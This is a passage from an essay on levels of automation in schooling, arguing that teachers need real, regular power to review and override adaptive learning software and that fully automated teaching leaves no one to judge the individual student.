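The main review should therefore be frequent and in person. Ten minutes a week with each of 28 students takes four hours and 40 minutes, which is substantial but realistic for a teacher. The teacher should ask the student to explain a piece of work without the program, and should judge the student's progress before opening the record. Students should also take tests that the software company did not write. Someone who can't teach the subject would struggle to do this review well, so guides who only motivate students are not a substitute for teachers.

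If these conversations always end with the teacher encouraging the student to continue, the teacher's judgement has become nominal. Over a year with 28 students, a teacher would probably change at least one student's programme. If that never happens, either the software has been right every time or the teacher doesn't really have the power to disagree with it.

Some of this automation happens without the school's involvement. In the interviews by Topali and colleagues, seven of the 12 students described generative AI as a teacher available 24 hours a day. A teacher can't adjust or turn off a chatbot that a student uses at home, but can still have students explain their homework in class and base important assessments on work done there. This lets the teacher judge what the student has learned, though not how the chatbot taught it.

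### Level 5: no teacher acts

At level 5, teachers by definition cannot exercise professional judgement over the teaching. If a teacher can step in for a particular student, the teaching is no longer fully automated.

People can still exercise other kinds of judgement. Before the software goes into use, teachers, parents and elected officials can debate its aims, which methods it must not use, and what information it may keep. Teachers can also help to design it. Afterwards, independent examiners can test what students have learned, inspectors can read samples of the software's decisions, and the authorities can withdraw it. But these are all judgements about a system and the average student, and the people making them would not notice that one child's grandmother had died and decide to postpone fractions.

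Shneiderman allows full computer control when there is no time to ask a person, as with an airbag that has to act within a fraction of a second. That reason does not apply to deciding what a grieving student should do, because the school has at least until the next morning.
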